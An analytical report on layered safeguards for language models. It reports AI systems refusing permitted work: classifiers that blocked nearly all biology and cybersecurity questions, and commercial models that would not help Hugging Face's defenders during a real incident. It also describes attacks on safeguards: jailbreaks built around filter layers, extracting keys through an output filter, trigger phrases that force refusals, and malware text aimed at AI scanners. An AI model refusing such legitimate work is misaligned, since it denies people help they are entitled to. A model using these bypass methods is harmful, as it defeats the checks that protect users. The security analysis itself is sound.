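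This is strong evidence that a low score on a fixed test is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against an adaptive attacker. It is weaker evidence about layered defences, because the published rates are for each defence in isolation. They show that each layer was weak, and combining weak layers helps little even if they fail independently. Three independent filters that each miss 90% of attacks would together still miss about 73%.

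The middle claim, that a further filter adds little against an adaptive attacker, also concerns the attacker's effort, which Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out. They gave attackers plentiful computing power and tested only whether a defence could be broken. The filter tests also used prompt injections, which often ask for routine actions such as sending an email, and these are easier to pass off as ordinary work than a request for a weapon recipe.

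### Two tests of complete systems

Two studies of layered systems appear to reach opposite conclusions. Xin and colleagues ran ten known attacks on seven models through six filters, and found that nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter. McKenzie and colleagues, at FAR.AI, got past a layered system 71% of the time.

The finding that at least one of the six filters catches nearly every attack needs a correction, because PromptGuard also flagged all 417 harmless prompts, and a filter that flags everything will catch any attack. The result holds up reasonably well without PromptGuard. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that Xin and colleagues used as a filter, usually let through less than 5% of the jailbreaks while flagging 14% of the harmless prompts. It was slow, taking about seven seconds per conversation, and each conversation cost about one cent.

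Xin and colleagues' data also include filters with nearly opposite blind spots. The table shows how often each of two filters missed two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

| Filter | CodeChameleon attack | AdvPrompter attack |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 100% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 0% | 82% |

On an even mix of the two attacks, GradSafe would miss 53% and InjecGuard 41%. If their misses were unrelated, about 22% of the attacks would get past both. At most 3% could, because InjecGuard caught every example of one attack and GradSafe caught 94% of the other. Against known attacks, two mediocre filters can therefore do much better together than they would if their misses were unrelated. But an attacker who knows about both filters will look for something that both miss.

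McKenzie and colleagues did look for it. They first tried several safety classifiers that companies had released publicly, and were surprised to find that Gemma 2, an ordinary Google model, filtered better than these when given instructions and a few examples. The resulting system stopped every conventional attack, but an attack designed around its layers succeeded 71% of the time. When they developed the attack on one system and used it on another they couldn't study, it succeeded 33% of the time.

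The studies measured different attackers, so their results don't conflict. Most of the attacks Xin and colleagues ran were designed to overcome a model's own refusals, without accounting for filters. When McKenzie and colleagues used attacks of that kind, their filters did at least as well as those in the other study. A company can expect similar results against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but much worse results against people who attack its layers one at a time.

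Even the fitted attack lost some effectiveness in getting past the filters. With no filters in place, it did worse than the best conventional attack.

The 71% isn't an estimate for commercial systems, which differ from the test system in ways that could make them easier or harder to break. McKenzie and colleagues let their filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a company could tolerate, which should have made the test system harder to break. But the models were probably much smaller than commercial ones, the filters lacked the extensive training data that Anthropic generates for its classifiers, and the attacker could see which layer had blocked each failed attempt. The tests covered only questions about weapons, in English.

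The 33% result may matter more to a company that has fixed that last problem. It shows that different layered systems can share weaknesses, so an attacker can develop an attack on a similar system run privately, where nobody is watching for suspicious accounts. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep their filter models strictly separate from any models the public can download. They also recommend giving refusals the same format and timing whichever layer produces them, and testing with attacks designed for the whole system.

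### Measuring the overlap

Neither study measured how often particular safeguards miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this in August 2026, with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: a guard model (a language model used as a safety classifier), two probes, two filters that look for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a component that makes several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. An automated attack then adapted to each safeguard in turn, using 100 harmful requests.

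With no safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the majority-vote component cut it to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the assembled system and repeated the work on Llama-2, an older model that refuses more readily. They compared the results with a prediction based on the tests of individual safeguards, which counted a request as vulnerable only if the attack had beaten every safeguard on it.

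| System | Best single safeguard | Predicted from separate tests | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 5% | 1% | 6% |

One good filter was far more effective than six weak safeguards combined. On Vicuna, combining the six lowered the attack success rate by about 7 percentage points compared with the best of them alone, less than half the improvement expected from testing them separately. On Llama-2, combining them gave no improvement.

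Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to safeguards that interfere with one another. Luck may explain much of it. The automated attack is partly random, and when they ran it twice on Vicuna with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had an average correlation of only 0.62. By the formula for two layers, both runs would succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

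or 67% of requests, although each run succeeded on 74% and there was nothing to get past. Separate tests can therefore make a system look safer than it is even if the layers do nothing at all. Whichever explanation is right, a company can't work out the strength of its system by combining tests of the parts.

The correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the attack on an unprotected model is also a useful baseline for the safeguards. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so no pair clearly overlapped more than the two unprotected runs. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests succeed easily against Vicuna and others rarely do. After Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17. Knight and Leveson had suspected similar differences in difficulty of causing shared failures in software.

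The miss rates depended on the attack. One of the text filters blocked all 100 prompts from one kind of attack and none from another. The guard model let through 3% of the first automated attack but 19% of a second kind, which tried about 24 candidate prompts per request instead of 720. The overlap between two safeguards can therefore vary widely from one attack to another, so a single figure for how well they complement each other can mislead.

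Combining the safeguards also produced extra false positives. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, Vicuna alone refused 8. The seven safeguards, tested separately, refused 60 different prompts between them, but the complete system refused 83. No safeguard had refused the other 23 on its own. Some safeguards change the prompt or its context, so later ones no longer process exactly what the user wrote.

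The measurements come from small, old models and single questions, and the method works only for safeguards that fail fairly often. The guard model failed too rarely for anyone to estimate its overlap with the others. Researchers therefore know least about the overlap between the strong filters that leading companies rely on. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 with blocking on and off measured its filters together, so it doesn't show how much each one added to the others.

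### What makes layers different

The surest way to make two layers differ is to give them different information. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares filters given only the prompt with filters also given the answer, using 41,944 exchanges with seven small open models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, filters trained on such exchanges scored up to 0.885 with the answer and between 0.05 and 0.51 without it. A prompt alone often doesn't determine whether the answer will be harmful. Only 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful answer from any model, and only 3.5% of those got one from all seven.

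Training data can undo this advantage by giving different filters the same flaw. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines nine guard models from six families and traces one such flaw to two public datasets, in which a superficial feature of an answer almost always went with the label "harmless". The guards trained on those datasets were the most likely to change a correct verdict of "harmful" when that feature appeared. If a company combined two of these guards, both would have this weakness.

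Some weaknesses are more widespread. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models, one class of disguised requests hurt performance more than any other. Two of the leading guards had F1 scores of only 35 and 30 out of 100 when judging the final answers to these requests. Such requests resemble the 5% of attacks in the worked example that defeat every layer, and adding a third guard of the same kind would help little.

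Buying filters from different companies may do less than expected to stop them failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the test questions that both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that choosing more varied models removes only about one wrong answer in ten under majority voting, partly because today's models offer little variety to choose from. Both papers mainly used test questions with definite answers, so the overlap between safety filters could be larger or smaller. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) warns against the extreme case, using the same model to answer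 requests and to guard the answers.

A filter can also use a different signal, the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does alongside its external classifier. The better of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes caught 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but blocked none of the 300 prompts that the automated attack adapted to it on Vicuna. The attack changed the activations as well as the words, so a company that adds a probe still has to test it against attacks designed to fool it.

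## Can a filter itself become a weakness?

Layers that fail on the same attacks add less protection than the same number of independent layers, but they don't take any away. Blocking alone can't let more attacks through, so a filter can make a model less secure only if it does some other kind of harm. Researchers and security companies have found several possible examples. In most of them, the attacker is trying to obtain private data, lock somebody out of a service, or get a malicious file past a scanner, rather than get a forbidden answer.

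### Filters that contain secrets

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word. Some developers therefore add an output filter that compares each answer with the training data and blocks copies. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a filter can leak the data it is meant to protect.

If a filter perfectly blocks passages from the training data, any passage the system produces was not in that data. If the system fails to produce a passage that the model would almost certainly have written without the filter, the passage probably was in the data. An attacker who can guess a passage can therefore test whether the model was trained on it.

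Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with millions of users. They tested it with code that programmers had added to a public project on different dates. With its filter on, Copilot could produce all the code from after October 2021, which indicated that its developers had last collected training data around that month. The training code was already public, so this leak did little harm.

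In a more worrying simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues put a filter around GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. The filter's list of forbidden text included 1,000 private keys, the long random strings that give access to other computers. The models had never trained on these keys, so an attacker could learn about them only through the filter. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries. The success rate was almost the same for the smallest model and for one more than 20 times larger, as expected if the leak came from the filter.

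This is the clearest support for the strong claim, since adding the filter raised the attacker's success rate from zero to nine in ten. The result would be less clear-cut in a real system, where a model trained on the keys might have memorised a few and repeated them to anyone who asked. The filter would prevent that but expose the rest of the keys to a patient attacker.

Mathematical privacy guarantees don't solve the problem if they cover only the model. Under a guarantee called differential privacy, adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most

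e^ε

apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means more privacy. The guarantee doesn't extend to a filter that holds its own copy of the data. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a similar gap when developers remove near-duplicates from the training data before training. In one test the calculated ε was 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7, but the true value for the whole process was at least 7.5, which allows about 1,800. They still recommended removing duplicates, because models memorise repeated text so readily that leaving it in would be worse.

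Filters can also leak other users' requests. Some defences record every user's requests, so that an attacker can't hide by switching accounts, and reject any new request that closely resembles an earlier one. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked one such defence for image classifiers. They submitted images and, by checking which ones the system rejected, could tell with perfect accuracy which of 2,000 images another user had already submitted. An attacker has to guess the image first, but this attack would not work on a model without the shared record.

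Developers can limit both leaks. A company can remove keys and personal details from its data before training the model or building the filter. To limit leaks from the shared record, Debenedetti and colleagues suggested rejecting a request only after a random number of similar ones, but did not test this. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built to catch attacks split across accounts is somewhat similar because it reacts to groups containing several suspicious requests. An attacker would probably learn less from it about any one customer, but that would need testing.

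### Making a filter block the wrong people

False positives are usually accidents. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) asked whether an attacker could cause them on purpose. Many programs insert a user's words into a stored template before sending them to a model. An attacker who tampers with the template can add a short phrase that triggers the filter every time, so the user gets only refusals. This is a denial-of-service attack, meaning one that makes a service unusable.

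Zhang and colleagues made Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier from Meta, block more than 97% of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters to them. That attack relied on full knowledge of the classifier. When they could only send requests and observe the results, they still got between 51% and 87% blocked, depending on where the added text appeared. The same approach worked on GPT-4o less than 16% of the time, but that figure measures the model's own refusals, so it doesn't show that commercial filters resist the attack better than Llama Guard does.

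Zhang and colleagues found no good way to fix the filter itself. Two existing defences made the attack less effective, but they left the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests while blocking more than 10% of harmless ones. The practical remedy is to inspect the template and remove the phrase. The attacker also has to break into the user's software or trick the user into installing a doctored template, and anyone who can do that can usually do more harm than causing refusals. Attackers might choose this method mainly because the victim may take a while to notice the cause.

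Malware authors have since tried to exploit unwanted refusals. Security companies now use language models to read suspicious files, and those models refuse some subjects. In September 2026, WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, published by the security company ESET, described a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added text on a forbidden subject that did not affect how the script ran, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) had reported a similar trick in June.

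ESET's account establishes what the group attempted, but not whether it fooled anyone. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) gives some idea of how often such attempts work. Fetterman, who works at Cisco's security research group Talos, examined 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026 that contained text aimed at AI analysts. The most successful techniques swung the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure isn't specific to provoked refusals, because the samples also include comments that simply claim the file is harmless. One such comment turned up word for word in nine further scripts by at least four different actors, which shows that the trick is easy to copy but is little evidence of how well it works.

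A scanner without the safeguard would have kept reading, so a safeguard can help an attacker outside the laboratory. The attack works if the scanning software passes any file the model won't discuss, but if the software quarantines the file after a refusal, the trick draws attention to the malware. Fetterman recommends building scanners that treat text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction, and notes that defenders can always detect the attacker's text because it has to be readable to work.

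### Refusals that reveal a flaw

If a programmer asks a model to examine a piece of software and a filter blocks the answer because it describes an exploitable flaw, the programmer might reasonably conclude from the block that the software has a flaw. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* made this argument in October 2026, calling the method "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery" and presenting it as something defenders can use, though attackers could presumably use it too.

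CrowdStrike sells security products and is developing its own security models with Nvidia (Villamil, 2026, *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models*), so it benefits if customers doubt the safeguards on general-purpose models. Without independent confirmation, its account is weak evidence of how often the method works, although the reasoning behind it is sound.

Some invented figures show how much a block might reveal. Say that 1% of the functions in a program contain an exploitable flaw, and that the filter blocks the model's review of 60% of the flawed functions and 5% of the sound ones. The chance that a blocked function is flawed is then

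(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.11

or 11%. An attacker who examined only blocked functions would find a flaw in about one of every nine, compared with one in 100 when choosing at random.

That would be a useful clue, but without the filter the model would have given the attacker the flaw itself and explained it. So the filter still leaves the attacker worse off, unless it detects flaws that the model would have missed or not revealed. The case of the private keys was different because the filter contained information that the model lacked.

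A company can stop refusals from revealing whether code is flawed by making the filter block flawed and sound code equally often. For instance, the filter could refuse every request to search for exploitable flaws before the model looks at the code, but this would also block engineers who want to find and fix those flaws.

### More guards, less security

These faults are all technical, but the best-known argument that extra protection can backfire is about people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gave three reasons why more guards might make the sites less secure.

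The first is that an added component can bring down the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation, and Ghaffarzadegan illustrates this one with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another stops, but each engine is also one more that might catch fire and destroy the plane. If each of n engines stops with probability q and catches fire with probability c, the chance of losing the plane is roughly

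qⁿ + n × c

Suppose q is one in 1,000 and c is one in 100,000. A plane with one engine is then lost on about 1,010 of every million flights. Adding a second engine cuts that to 21, but adding a third raises it to 30.

At a nuclear site, the equivalent of a fire is a guard who works for the thieves. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, written by Sagan and the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn and published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. An AI filter could also cause harm itself, rather than just miss the same attacks as other layers, if a flaw in its software exposed the conversations it reads.

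Sagan's second reason is that people make less effort when they expect others to catch a problem. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, but the spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. The harm depends heavily on how much people shirk, as Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan. The table shows three of Bunn's examples, in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and each extra guard makes all of them less effective. It assumes that the force succeeds if at least one guard stops the attack.

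| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points per extra guard | Each loses 15% of their effectiveness | Each loses 5% of their effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's own assumption, shown in the first column of results, a force of six is useless. Bunn found the milder assumptions more plausible because many real sites employ large numbers of guards, and the people running those sites evidently don't think the guards are useless. Nobody had published data on how strong the effect was. Bunn also described ways that larger forces help. For example, guards may run away if they expect to lose, which is less likely in a larger force, and a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task.

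A classifier gives a request the same score whether or not another classifier will check it afterwards, so the part of Sagan's argument about shirking applies only to the people who build, test and supervise the filters. An engineer might tolerate a weak input filter because the output filter will probably catch what it misses.

The third reason is that people who feel well protected take greater risks. An AI company might train its model less carefully because it has good filters, or release a more capable model than it otherwise would. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, this overconfidence left the system more exposed to infiltrators but did not make security backfire by itself. Infiltrators alone did, and shirking made their effect worse. Security improved at first as managers hired guards, then fell before reaching its target, so the managers hired more. This result depends on the assumption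 that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed while their number grew. The simulation shows what would follow if Sagan's effects were strong, but it doesn't measure how strong they are.

There is little evidence from AI developers. OpenAI measured slightly weaker biology refusals in GPT-5.6 Sol, which could mean that the company had begun to rely on its filters, or equally that it wanted the model to refuse fewer harmless prompts. Bunn advised measuring the effect with mock attacks run by people independent of the guard force. For AI, outside testers could attack each new model with its filters off and record whether the models get easier to break as the filters get stronger. The testers would also need to know how the company's training and release decisions had changed, which outsiders rarely know.

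Norman added a fourth reason, which is that people work around safeguards that get in their way. Dedicated workers prop open locked doors and write down long passwords because they have work to finish. Something similar may be starting among security staff. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to attacks, and urges organisations to seek "operational sovereignty" over the AI they use for defence. If those teams move to models with fewer safeguards, the original filter no longer protects anything they do. Bianco argues for moving but doesn't establish how many teams have done so.

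### How much of the strong claim survives

People who favour filters can reasonably reply that, in most of these cases, the filter traded one kind of security for another. Security engineers distinguish keeping data secret from keeping a service available, and both differ from preventing misuse. The filter that leaked private keys still stopped the model from copying its training text. In Zhang and colleagues' work, Llama Guard failed users by blocking too much, but it gave nobody a dangerous answer. A company that mainly wants to stop people using its model to make weapons might accept either fault, while a hospital whose staff depend on the service might not.

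The malware scanner example is harder to dismiss, because the scanner exists to protect against attackers and the safeguard can undermine that protection. But changing how the scanner handles refusals would fix most of the problem while keeping the safeguard.

The strong claim is about a company that turns on a filter and changes nothing else. Sagan's argument supports a different claim, that a filter could leave the public less safe by leading people to shirk or become overconfident. If a company releases a model with twice the dangerous ability because its filters stop half of the attacks, the public gains nothing, even though the filters work exactly as measured. The mistake is the decision to release the model, and removing the filters afterwards would make matters worse.

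A filter can therefore make a system less secure if it stores secrets that the model doesn't have, if it lets one user learn about another, or if other software treats its refusal as a sign that the input is safe. None of these cases shows that a filter makes it easier to get the dangerous answers it was designed to block, and none supports a general rule that adding filters weakens a system.

Designers can avoid these faults, but the fix sometimes creates another weakness. If a company kept each customer's history separate, customers couldn't learn about one another's requests, but the company would lose its best way to notice an attacker who spreads a search for jailbreaks over thousands of accounts.

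## What wider filters cost: the case of Claude Fable 5

A company can block more attacks by adding filters or by lowering the thresholds on the ones it has. Either way, it also blocks more innocent people, including some who protect others from attack. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block very widely, then spent months trying to block less.

### Why false positives add up

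Each extra filter catches some attacks that the others missed, but it also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones. Each filter misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, and the filters' errors are unrelated. A harmless request gets through three filters only if all three pass it, so the share that the system wrongly blocks is

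1 − 0.995³ = 0.0149

or about 14,900 of the million.

| Filters | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 9,975 | 55 |
| 3 | 1 | 14,925 | 550 |

The third filter stops nine more attacks and blocks another 4,950 harmless requests. Each filter blocks nearly as many harmless requests as the one before, but it has only a tenth as many attacks left to stop.

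If all three filters wrongly blocked the same requests, the total would be only 5,000, but filters that similar would probably miss the same attacks too. A company could instead block a request only when two filters agree, as in Anthropic's two-stage cascade. Two of these filters would then block just 25 harmless requests in a million but miss 190 of the 1,000 harmful ones, because an attack would get through if either filter missed it.

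Real safeguards can do worse than the arithmetic predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, setting the adjustable ones to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions, and found that this rate did not hold for other harmless prompts. A low false positive rate on general traffic is therefore weak evidence of how often a filter will interrupt a biologist or a security engineer.

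Users are more likely to notice the problem in long sessions. If errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block with one filter and a 78% chance with three.

### A launch with a wide margin

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers that sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic initially hid one group of safeguards from users, but began announcing them within two days.

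Anthropic made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch and blocked almost everything in biology. It later explained that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This is a reasonable argument for a wide filter, since programmers who never ask about biology lose nothing and biologists get Opus 4.8, which was already available.

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus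 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals counted refusals as wrong answers.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards. Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also said Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which does not disable the separate classifiers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless described the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed.

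The two sides were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak". Getting past a model's refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but if Anthropic's account is right, the outer layers still prevented serious harm, as defence in depth is meant to do. However, Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product. More worryingly, UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief test before launch, although no tester had completed one.

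### The Amazon report and the suspension

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a bypass its researchers had found. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

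At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, who lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review the findings, described the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it.

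Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that a repair shows where the flaw was, so an attacker could use the same answer. Moussouris replied that finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders do every day. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse its order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

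The government also had a serious concern. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported officials' reasoning that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, only the safeguards kept the strongest available hacking ability from the public, so even a small hole required an urgent response. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic was "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

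Anthropic answered by running the same tests on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because people already knew about the flaws or had planted them. A better test, which Anthropic's comparison did not include, would have used the same bypass on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 had repaired those as well, an attacker could have learned something they could not have learned from any other model.

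### How far a bypass reaches

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and real danger starts at 0.6. If the company blocks everything above 0.5, a trick that lowers scores by 0.15 lets through some dangerous requests. If it blocks everything above 0.2, the same trick only lets through requests originally scored up to 0.35, well below the danger level. A universal jailbreak would lower the scores of nearly all dangerous requests enough to get them through.

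A wide margin offers less certain protection when a trick lowers some scores more than others. A request to repair code can look ordinary whether the flaw is trivial or extremely valuable. The margin is therefore better at stopping requests that go slightly past the boundary than requests disguised to hide how dangerous they are.

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published four categories of cyber requests and how it wanted the classifiers to treat each one.

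| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
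| Benign use | Debugging, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth. Anthropic placed the Amazon bypass there, as a minor jailbreak that unlocked routine defensive work.

The draft severity scale that Anthropic published at the same time gives a similar result. The Amazon technique would probably have scored high for how easily an attacker could obtain it, because it needed no unusual wording. But if weaker models can do everything the technique unlocked, its capability gain is zero, and the scoring stops at the lowest level.

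That rule prevents alarm over a trick that gives attackers nothing. It also makes the score depend heavily on one judgement, which varies with the examples that assessors try. They would score the technique at zero if they looked only at the flaws in Amazon's report, but might score it higher if they tried it on harder code. The scale lets them raise the score for a jailbreak that has no quick fix or becomes much worse when combined with others. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it wrote the scale while defending its own model, although it involved Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the drafting.

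### The new classifier

While the models were suspended, Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

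Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Moussouris, who had predicted this, responded in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that attackers could carry on with other models. She wanted to remove only the safeguards most likely to get in defenders' way and to add heavily to computing costs.

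The 99% figure is for one technique that Anthropic already knew about. Like OpenAI's drop to zero for GPT-5.6, it doesn't measure how well the filter would work against a modified version of the attack.

### Narrowing the filters

Anthropic began narrowing Fable 5's filters on 7 August, starting with biology. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%. People could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

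The line is hard to draw in biology because the same work can serve opposite purposes. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic describes two changes that could explain the 85% fall in fallbacks: the classifier became better at distinguishing requests, and Anthropic moved the boundary to let more through. Users clearly benefit. Anthropic checked that the classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use content, but it published no miss rate from before or after the update, so the effect on security is unknown. The added risk may well be small, because many of the requests newly let through were about everyday health.

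The cyber filters followed on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people using its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of the fall came from a policy change, as Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software flaws. Anthropic still redirected requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or search for flaws in compiled programs. Because of the policy change, the 60% overstates how much better the classifier became at avoiding mistakes.

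In the system card, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks. Its classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to narrow the filters. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

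Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, still has these fallbacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most applications send flagged cyber questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. In June, Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, but by November Anthropic also offered Opus 5.5. A wrongful block on a cyber question is therefore worse for a user than it was at launch, even if such blocks happen less often.

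### Defenders who could not get help

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The security team wanted to use AI to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

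The disclosure doesn't name the commercial models, so it isn't evidence about Fable 5, but it does show that safeguards blocked defenders during a real attack. Anthropic's July list classes incident response and malware analysis as benign, so if its classifiers had blocked such work, that would have been a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. Hugging Face didn't say how much time it lost. It recommended that other companies prepare a model they can run themselves, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

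David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argued that defenders need the same abilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them.

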